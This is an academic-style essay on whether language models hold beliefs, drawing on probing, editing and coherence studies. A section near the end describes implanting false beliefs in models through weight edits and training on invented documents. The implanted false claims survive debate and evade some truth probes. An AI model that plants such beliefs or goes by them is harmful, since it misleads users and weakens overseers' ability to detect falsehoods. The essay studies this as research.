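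This curvature matters when editing the activations. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, the usual method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. But the midpoint between two points on a curve generally lies off the curve. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle of radius 1, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre. In the experiment, the straight edit moved the mean to 500 but spread the predicted numbers much too widely. An edit that followed the curve kept the spread close to 100.

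An independent reproduction found the same curves and the same advantage for edits that follow them. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that a probe for an intermediate mean closely resembles a blend of the neighbouring probes, but this resemblance was considerably weaker in the reproduction, even with the original code.

It is less clear that these curves show a posterior. A posterior over the mean would represent how unsure the model is about the mean. After 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer's uncertainty about the mean would be only about 100/√1000, or 3. The curves instead track the mean and spread of the numbers the model predicts. The researchers also made the straight and curved edits in the last layer, where activations determine the output almost directly. The edits therefore show how the model encodes its prediction, but they don't show that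 it has a separate estimate of the source.

The model's response to a sudden change gives better evidence of inference. After 1,000 numbers centred on 300, the list switched to numbers centred on 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700. The predicted spread first widened, as it should when the distribution is uncertain, and took about 300 tokens to settle.

Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. A hundred numbers after the switch, such an observer would still expect an average of

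(1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700)/1,100 ≈ 336

The model adapted far faster than this observer would, so it was not doing the same thing. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster at later switches, which suggests that it had also picked up the pattern of switching.

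### One posterior for each agent

Many texts have several sources, such as the speakers in a conversation. Suppose each of two speakers is either calm or angry. A full belief state has four probabilities, one for each combination. But if the speakers' moods are independent given the text so far, all four can be calculated from the probability that each speaker is calm. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the probability that both are calm is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the other three are calculated the same way.

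Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in Feedback* that a joint belief state can still split into separate ones for each agent when the agents react to each other, as long as the observer sees everything they do. Their agents are simple machines that take an input, change their hidden state and produce an output. In one set-up, each agent passes its output to the next, as in the game of telephone. With three agents, a joint belief state takes up to 9³ − 1 = 728 dimensions, while separate ones take 3 × 8 = 24 in total. The activations of transformers trained on sequences from this set-up varied along about as many dimensions as separate belief states would require.

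The researchers also edited the activations of a network trained on two agents, replacing the part that represented one agent's state with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict with that one change. Edits worked less well for some other pairs of agents. When the researchers hid one agent's actions, the two agents could no longer be tracked separately, because a guess about either one then depended on the guess about the other. The networks' activations then spread over more dimensions, as the theory predicts.

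### Whether a posterior is a proto-belief

A posterior has several features of belief. "The coin is A" is a claim, and 0.94 resembles a credence in it. The state can favor A when the coin is B, since B sometimes produces two heads in a row. It also changes with the evidence, as beliefs should. In Ehrlich and colleagues' experiment, editing the state for one agent changed the predictions in the way the edited content implied.

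One objection is that the hidden causes may exist only in the researchers' description. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many sources can produce the same sequences. A network trained on tosses has no contact with coins, and we could equally well describe its state as a forecast that most of the coming tokens will be heads. This is the dispute over whether activations represent the world or only text. Even if activations represent only text, the network's state still amounts to a claim, because a forecast about tokens can be false.

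Another difficulty is that these posteriors may be nearly as isolated as the thermostat's reading. No one has shown that they are useful for anything except predicting what comes next in the same sequence.

That seems a good reason to deny that they are full beliefs, but not to deny that they are proto-beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues' states qualify as proto-beliefs for much the same reason as Othello-GPT's representations of board squares. They represent something that may or may not be the case, and the network relies on them accordingly. Shai and colleagues' states are only candidates, because nobody edited them in that experiment. Sarfati and colleagues' states are also only candidates, because a state in the last layer might encode only the prediction.

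Researchers could test for something closer to belief by describing the two coins to a language model, showing it two heads and editing its state for the coin at an early layer. Changing the posterior probability of coin A from 0.94 to 0.06 should lower the predicted chance of heads from 0.76 to 0.24. It should also change which coin the model names, which bets it recommends and whether it advises a friend to borrow the coin for a game that rewards heads. These effects would show that the model uses the state for many tasks, not just prediction. The model should answer without writing out its reasoning, since models can change their estimates as they reason.

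### Noor and the oat milk

Ehrlich and colleagues describe the states they found as beliefs about agents. Other researchers have instead looked for representations of what an agent believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like that of Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement follows the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk".

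Each statement has one label for whether it is true in the story and another for whether Noor believes it. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict both labels from the outputs of the attention heads in Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true in the story. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy.

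Noor's label is harder because it depends on both whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. She believes a true statement only if she saw the swap, and a false one only if she didn't. A linear probe can't compute this label from those two facts alone, as with the black discs in Othello. The successful heads must therefore contain information that already combines what happened with what Noor saw.

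To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers added directions from the probes to the activations. Mistral-7B originally answered 33% of questions about false beliefs and 95% of questions about true beliefs correctly. Adding the direction for Noor's label had almost no effect. Adding a direction for statements that Noor believes but that are false raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% and lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. Part of the effect may be a general push towards answers that contradict the facts of the story. But the model also got both versions of a story right in 58% of cases, up from 31%. Adding the same direction to both versions could achieve that only if the model already distinguished them.

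### How a model looks up what Carla believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which a model, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gets from a story to the answer to a question about a character's beliefs. Each story follows a fixed template. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character can see what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

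The model finds "coffee" with a method the researchers call a lookback. It puts one copy of a label next to the information it may need later, and another copy at the place that will need it. Attention then matches the two copies, much as a cloakroom attendant matches a ticket to the number on a coat. For Carla's cup, it works like this:

1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
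2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second character" and "second container" together with "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the last token. Attention matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. A second lookback uses "second drink" to find the word itself and bring "coffee" to the last token.

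To test whether the model uses order labels rather than the words themselves, Prakash and colleagues ran a second story in which Carla fills her cup first, this time with tea. They copied the activation at the last token from this run into the original run. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the word. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. We would expect this if the activation meant "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

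If the prompt adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model should also be able to say what she believes is in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues found that the model uses another lookback to do this. It creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use that label to retrieve information about Bob. This information is probably Bob's order label, though this can't be determined from stories with only two characters. In the layers where this lookback takes place, copying activations from a story in which Carla can see Bob worked only when the researchers copied them at both the visibility sentence and the question, because replacing only one left the two copies of the label mismatched.

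This is good evidence that the model combines separate pieces of information instead of relying on familiar phrases, but weaker evidence of anything specific to belief. The first two lookbacks would work just as well for the question "What did Carla pour into the cup?", and only the step about who can see whom concerns what a character could know. Characters in these stories can be ignorant but not mistaken, since nobody swaps the drinks. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters have false beliefs. All the main experiments used stories that the model already answered correctly, so they don't explain its failures.

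### Fragile records and how to repair them

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues repeated Zhu and colleagues' probing on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for what is true in the story were nearly perfect, and reached 95% accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B. The belief probes were more accurate on larger models and on models trained further after pretraining.

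Accuracy on the character's belief generally fell when the researchers then added ten random tokens to the prompt, a second statement from another story, or a note that the statement referred to the end of the story. The note should have made the task clearer. Accuracy rose when the prompt included what the character had believed at first. Probes for the facts of the story stayed about 95% accurate or better throughout these changes. Random tokens shouldn't change anyone's view of what Noor believes, though a second statement might confuse a human reader too.

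Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected many wrong answers. For a set of stories, they subtracted the activations for a wrong answer from those for the right one, averaged the differences and added the result to the model's activations while it processed its answer. When asked what a character believed, Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions of a story correctly 47% of the time without this change and 91% of the time with it. Adding the same averaged differences also helped the model predict what a character would do and infer her belief from her actions.

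They interpret the direction as taking another person's perspective. But the difference between right and wrong answers may also contain something more general, such as a tendency to choose the right answer. The edit improved results even when taking the character's perspective wasn't necessary. Results rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs, and they also improved on control stories in which the event changes nothing that matters to her. Repeating the edit with a direction learned from right and wrong answers about the story's facts would show how much of the improvement comes from perspective-taking.

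### The story's facts and the model's own view

Zhu and colleagues treat the probe for what is true in the story as showing the model's own belief. Bortoletto and colleagues similarly label it "self", and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), treats the omniscient reader's view as the model's. This reading probably comes from tests on children, in which the facts of the test are also the child's own beliefs. A child watches someone move a marble from a basket to a box, and has to set aside what she knows to say where an absent person will look.

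A model reading about Noor is in a different position. There is no pitcher, and the narrator supplies both the facts and what Noor knows of them. The model can record both without taking anything to be so outside the story, just as someone can follow a novel's plot without believing it. A story that contradicts well-known facts makes the difference visible. Suppose the narrator states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that Mia thinks it is Melbourne:

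| State | Content | Mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior over the causes of the text | Someone probably made this up | The text is a sincere report |
| Record of Mia's belief | Mia thinks it is Melbourne | In the story, she thinks something else |
| Record of the story's facts | In the story, it is Sydney | The narrator gives another city |
| The model's own view | It is Canberra | Australia has a different capital |

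Even if a model perfectly records Mia's belief that Melbourne is the capital of Australia, it may have no view of its own about Australia. A spreadsheet with a column for characters and another for cities could hold the same record. The record could itself be a belief about what Mia thinks, which is more plausible when Mia is a real user and the model relies on the record to correct her. But someone can know exactly what Mia thinks about Australia without having any opinion on whether she is right.

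The posterior is more closely related to the model's own view, because facts about the world help cause many texts. If three independent travel diaries describe visits to the parliament in Canberra, the best explanation is that the parliament is there. A model that inferred this and relied on it in other tasks would have something much closer to a belief about Australia than to a record of what the diarists thought.

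Researchers could apply the existing probes to Mia's story. If the probe for the facts classifies "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true, it detects what is true in the story, not what the model accepts. To look for the model's own view, they could have the user ask which city Australia's real parliament meets in, and search for a state that represents Canberra and guides the answer. Editing that state should change the answer about the real parliament, but not the answers about Mia or the capital in the story.

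## Whether candidate beliefs are coherent, stable and owned by one believer

Suppose researchers found that the model reading Mia's story has an internal state that represents Canberra and guides its answer about Australia's real parliament. We would still hesitate to call that state a belief if the model gave a probability of 0.7 to "Canberra is the capital" and 0.6 to "Canberra is not the capital". The same is true if the model stopped saying Canberra is the capital whenever a user questioned it, or denied it while playing a character. People occasionally do all of these things and still have beliefs. With a language model, the conflicting answers might also come from different believers.

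### Probabilities that should fit together

Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For any claim A,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If exactly one of several claims must be true, their probabilities also have to add up to 1. Bayes' rule governs how a credence in a hypothesis H should change on learning some evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H)·P(H) / P(E)

Someone with a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.6 that it isn't should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if she buys both, she spends $1.30 to get back $1 and loses 30 cents either way.

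In September 2026, Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for violations of this kind in two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers questions with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model, which they ran without a reasoning phase. They used 160 texts, each of which called for one of three labels, such as whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In separate requests, they asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, by comparing the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and by asking the model to state a number:

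| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 1.05 |
| Qwen, next-token probabilities | 0.293 | 66.5% | 0.74 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 11.9% | 1.05 |

By its next-token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The word "not" doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen was also too unlikely to answer "yes" when the negation was reworded to say that the label was one of the other two.

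Hofweber and colleagues propose reading a model's credences from its next-token probabilities. Read this way, Qwen's credences are badly incoherent. But Qwen's stated probabilities for the same questions were much closer to coherent, and they erred in the opposite direction. At least one of the two methods must be distorting whatever credences Qwen has, so some of the incoherence may come from the measurement.

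Chance differences between instances don't explain why the credences in a claim and its negation summed to 0.74 on average. Each question had its own request, so no single instance gave both answers in a pair. One person could give 0.7 to a claim and another 0.6 to its negation, though both have coherent credences, and perhaps two instances could do the same. But if every instance were coherent and they differed only by chance, the differences would cancel out and the average sum would be 1. Jev's answers also varied little when Li and colleagues repeated a question, and its violations were about five times as large as that variation would produce. So the form of the question must affect either the credence or its measurement.

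*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models' probabilities were often incoherent when related questions came in separate conversations, while those of stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. In a single dialogue, a model that has already written "0.7" for a claim can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the claim's negation. But people do the same when someone asks them for both numbers, and we don't treat that as evidence that they lack beliefs.

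### Updating on evidence

Responding to evidence coherently is harder. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. It measured the information processing gap, which is how far an update departs from Bayes' rule. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often led to better results on the tasks that used these probabilities.

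Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, since correct reasoning from wrong assumptions can do worse than a sloppy guess. Take a disease that affects 1% of patients, and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. After a positive result, the probability of disease is

0.009/(0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 0.08

If a model wrongly assumes that only 1% of healthy people test positive, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or about 0.48, that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the model raises its estimate only to 0.15, it violates the rule given its own assumption but ends up much closer to the truth. This kind of incoherence shows that the model isn't using everything it seems to accept about the test when it estimates the probability of disease, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates have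 stopped tracking the world.

A coherent believer also can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. If she gives a claim a credence of 0.6 today and expects to give it 0.7 tomorrow, she should give it 0.7 already. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Their probabilities drifted at first, even though their earlier answers contained no new information about the question.

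Models update less well as interactions get longer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a score for how closely a model's updates correlate with those Bayes' rule requires, and found that larger pretrained models score better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the score to models playing games with hidden information, using both the probabilities they stated and probabilities recovered from inside the network. In the early rounds, the internal updates were considerably closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones. Both then got worse, and the internal score fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple games, and by turn 3 in a version of poker and in The Chameleon, a more complex game.

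### How much incoherence belief tolerates

Belief can't require perfect coherence, because nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent. When people judge the probabilities of three or more options of which exactly one must be true, their answers tend to add up to more than 1. They also tend to judge an event more probable when someone describes it as a list of its parts. Li and colleagues looked for both patterns in Jev and Qwen. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, but Qwen didn't show this pattern, and neither system showed the second.

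People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. In simple experiments they usually revise their estimates in the right direction but too little. With the two coins described earlier, two heads should raise the probability of coin A from 0.5 to 0.94. The evidence favours A by 16 to 1, which adds ln 16, or about 2.77, to the logit of the probability. Someone who gave the evidence 60% of its proper weight would add only 1.66 and arrive at 0.84. She would still believe the coin was probably A and bet accordingly.

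Models and people perform similarly on some tasks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares two models with earlier results from people on a scenario involving doctors, nurses and gender. Models and people both came close to the Bayesian answer, but the order of the questions affected the models more. Models may be more coherent than people on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Li and colleagues mention a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed this rule almost perfectly.

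Yamin and colleagues, who tested whether models act on the probabilities they state, accept that a decision maker can genuinely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities. That seems right, but the fact that people are inconsistent too doesn't excuse every inconsistency in a model. Systems without beliefs can also contain errors, as when a spreadsheet's columns don't add up, so inconsistency alone doesn't make a model more like us.

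Hofweber and colleagues distinguish arational systems, such as toasters, to which no standard of rationality applies, from irrational ones, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, which break standards that do apply to them. A system with incoherent probabilities could be either. A tendency to notice and repair conflicts is one sign that the standards apply. Someone who learns that her credences of 0.7 and 0.6 guarantee a loss will normally change one of them. The stronger models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* did something similar when the related questions were in one dialogue, and reasoning before answering greatly improved their use of evidence.

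How much incoherence matters also depends on how it affects the model's inferences. If a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the Louvre being closed on Tuesdays and 0.25 to its being open, it can still plan Ben's trip sensibly. If it assigns 0.7 and 0.6, whether it sends him there may depend on which of the two claims it considers, and the state behind those numbers can hardly serve as a premise.

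### Beliefs that survive company

Two beliefs can be equally strong and still differ in how easily other claims weaken them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Their measure builds on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief should remain probable given anything its owner doesn't disbelieve.

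They first sort statements with a probe that has three outputs, for true, false and neither. The third class covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable class, and as a suspended judgement if "neither" is. The stability of a belief P is then

γ(P) = the fraction of other beliefs and suspended judgements x for which P(P|x) > t

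The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any statement it counts as a belief. To estimate P(P|x), the researchers run the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and apply a second probe. If t is 0.6 and four such sentences get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the stability of P is 0.75, because three of the four probabilities exceed t.

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The probability the probe gave a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The probabilities almost never satisfied all the coherence conditions exactly, but adjusting them by a few percentage points was typically enough.

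Most of the statements x are unrelated to P, which makes a drop in the score hard to interpret. Under the ordinary definition of conditional probability, learning that Surat is in India should not change the probability that Oslo is in Norway. If the score falls after such an addition, the model may be treating an irrelevant claim as a reason to doubt that Oslo is in Norway, or the extra words may just be disturbing the probe. Dies and colleagues found that different models tended to be unusually stable or unstable on the same statements, but they acknowledge that this could come from the statements or the measurement rather than from relations among a model's beliefs.

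They therefore also tested behaviour by matching pairs of beliefs to which the probe assigned the same probability, asking the model about each one, and then having a user disagree three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's probability for its first answer changed more on average for the less stable belief. The differences were typically only 0.01 to 0.03, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero. So the measure helps predict how a model behaves under pressure, but it predicts little about any particular belief.

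A model's answers can also stay consistent while the state behind them changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks an item from a list. The model could pick a penguin, answer that the item is a bird and can't fly, and then switch to an ostrich without contradicting itself. From the answers alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the model had switched items or had never picked one and only kept its answers consistent with at least one item on the list. The choice is closer to an intention than a belief, but a model's internal record of a fact about a patient could change unnoticed in the same way.

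### Asserting without believing

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it, as G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies the belief that the first half conveys.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, understand this. They put 200 claims into sentences of Moore's type, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. Nearly all the models rated these sentences as making less sense than harmless ones ("but that's okay") and more sense than contradictions ("but it isn't"), as people do. Paraphrasing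 made little difference. When Robin was instead reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without a reasoning phase and by 53 with one, far more than for the control sentences.

The models therefore distinguish asserting a claim from saying the words, but they don't seem to do it by thinking about what a speaker could mean. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what it could say if its evidence showed that the gate was closed but it believed that the gate was open. The models answered that they could say only that the gate was open. But when asked who might say Moore's sentence, the same models picked a speaker in exactly that position. In their written reasoning, Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. They apparently recognized the paradox from philosophy and applied it as a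 rule about sentences.

Chatbots sometimes state that Paris is the capital of France and then, when asked, say that an AI has no beliefs. From a person, this would be as absurd as Moore's sentence. If the model has no beliefs, the denial is true and its statement about Paris is more like Robin's reading from the worksheet. Training strongly influences what chatbots say about themselves, so the denial is weak evidence about whether the model has beliefs.

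### Facts written into the weights

Researchers can also give a model a claim it didn't have and see whether it comes to work like a belief. Early methods changed single facts directly in the weights. One of the matrices in a feed-forward network, W, turns a vector k into another vector, Wk, which the layer adds to the running total. When a text mentions the Louvre, k is typical of the Louvre, and Wk can supply the information that it is in Paris. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for replacing such a fact. They found a new vector v* that makes the model answer "Rome", then changed W so that k produces v*. In simplified form, the new matrix is

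W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Let W be the matrix that leaves every two-number vector unchanged, with k = (1, 1) and v* = (3, 1). The formula gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). The new matrix doesn't change (1, −1), which is at right angles to k. But it turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), so if (1, 0) were the vector for the Musée d'Orsay, the edit would also change the result for a museum it wasn't meant to affect. Meng and colleagues' full formula reduces such damage, and a later method, AlphaEdit, only allows edits that preserve the results for many other vectors.

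Researchers mostly judged these edits by whether the model repeated the new fact and drew simple conclusions from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher standard, which they call belief depth. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive instruction at the start of the prompt and with further training on 40,000 documents written by a language model. These documents, which included news stories and textbooks, took the claim for granted and were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

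To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery or estimating its maintenance budget. Both the instruction and the documents led the model to use the false temperature in these tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, much as a person might learn to say that the Louvre is in Rome but still direct visitors to Paris.

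The instruction failed the next test, which was whether the false claim would survive a challenge. When told that it had learned something false and should answer according to what it really believed, the model often went back to 350°F. After training on documents instead, the model usually kept the false claim, even through four rounds of debate with Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning didn't help another model, Qwen3-32B, find the mistake either. In one case it considered the common advice to bake at 350°F and rejected it.

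We should be careful about what we infer from a model's resistance to counterevidence. A believer ought to give up a false belief given good enough evidence against it, and Dies and colleagues note that a mistake that survives all counterevidence would be highly stable. In the debates, the model defended itself with details from the invented documents. A person who had read thousands of articles recommending 450°F or one who was just stubborn would probably do the same.

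Finally, Slocum and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the implanted claims with those of its genuine knowledge. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the claims had been implanted by the documents or by the instruction. Because the instructed model gave up the claim so easily, the probes may detect what a model is going along with at the moment, which could be a supposition rather than a belief.

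The researchers then trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, this time in an 8-billion-parameter model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, which were all the claims about events after its original training ended and three of five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues add that a detectable difference needn't mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which could have left a trace that the probes detected.

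Claims that contradict basic science were the hardest to implant. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The same weights produced both answers, so whether a single believer held inconsistent beliefs depends on what counts as the believer.

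### Whose belief it is

A user asks a chatbot whether the earth goes round the sun, and it says yes. The user then asks it to play a medieval astronomer, and the astronomer insists that the earth stands still. Each answer may express a belief, but it isn't obvious whose belief it would be.

Chalmers rejects two natural candidates for the believer. One is the abstract model, in effect the network's weights and design. The other is the hardware that runs it. A data centre may process successive messages of one conversation on different machines, and each machine may handle many conversations at once, so following the hardware would mean following pieces of unrelated conversations. That leaves his quasi-agent, which is tied to a single conversation.

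*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) supports a similar view by appealing to how transformers work. Attention draws on earlier activations, so a state formed while the model processes the user's first question can influence a much later reply, a little as a person's earlier thoughts influence her later ones. States in one conversation do not influence replies in another in this way.

They also take seriously two views based on personas, the characters that a model can adopt. Researchers have found directions in activation space, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits, so a persona could be a real pattern in the model rather than something users imagine. On the instance-persona view, the believer is one persona within one conversation. On the model-persona view, it is a persona that can recur in many conversations with the same model. The candidates give different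 accounts of the astronomer:

| Candidate believer | What happens when the assistant says the earth moves and the astronomer denies it |
|---|---|
| The weights | One believer has said both things, here and in thousands of other conversations |
| One instance | One believer has contradicted itself or is pretending |
| A persona in one instance | Two believers disagree, and both are gone when the conversation ends |
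| A persona of the model | Two believers disagree, and each can return in other conversations |

An implanted fact such as the false baking temperature is stored in the weights, so it is available to every instance and every persona. That makes the weights a shared source of beliefs. It gives less reason to call them a believer, because the weights by themselves never draw a conclusion or respond to what a user says.

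To decide whether the believer is the instance or its personas, we need evidence about what changes when the model speaks as the astronomer. The telescope test described earlier would help, especially if researchers also looked inside the model. If the same state, representing that the earth moves, guided both the assistant's answers and the astronomer's code, it would be natural to say that the instance has this belief and is playing a role. If the astronomer's code depended on a different state, representing that the earth stands still, the persona views would be more plausible.

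Representing a character's beliefs isn't enough to make the character a believer. In an example from Anthropic, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself. To do this well, the model has to track Linda's and David's beliefs and the views of the story's implied author. Few people would conclude that Linda has beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no such character does, including the ones that talk to us, which he regards as projections in the user's mind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against him.

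The assistant is a persona too, so anyone who denies that the medieval astronomer persona has beliefs needs a reason to treat the assistant differently. One possible reason is that truth is the standard for beliefs. Developers reward the assistant for true answers, whereas a model playing the astronomer well has to say false things about the solar system. This difference would make the assistant a better candidate for having beliefs, but it wouldn't show that the assistant is the same believer from one conversation to the next.

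### Failures of belief and failures of unity

Disagreement between conversations is evidence only against a single believer behind all of them. Smolin and Wilder found that separate runs on the same case could reach different probabilities, but two doctors who read the same file can also disagree while both having beliefs. So can the assistant and the astronomer, if personas are believers. If the instance is the believer, it may just be acting. The model that used the inverse cube law in one task and rejected it in another is a harder case. If the tasks were in separate conversations, there may have been two believers, but a single instance that did both would have a fragmented belief at best.

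The model treated 450°F as true because someone told it to, and stopped when someone told it to answer sincerely. Giving up an instructed claim under challenge is not a failure of belief. If anything, it is evidence that the model believed 350°F was correct all along.

AlphaEdit's shallow results count against belief. A model that gives the new temperature when asked but ignores it when writing code for an oven has no state that functions as a belief. Positing more believers doesn't change this, because no instance uses the claim as a premise. Qwen's next-token probabilities are less clear evidence against belief. Their average error is too large and too regular to come from many coherent instances disagreeing by chance, but the model's stated probabilities suggest that the problem may be using "yes" and "no" tokens to measure credence.

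The decline during long games happens within one conversation, so a change of instance can't explain it. A player who loses track of the cards after three turns still had beliefs about them on the first turn, and may have worse ones now. The decline is evidence against a lasting believer, even one that lasts only as long as the game. It is also evidence against belief to the extent that the model's internal estimates stop responding to what the other players do, because responding to evidence is part of what made those estimates candidates for belief.
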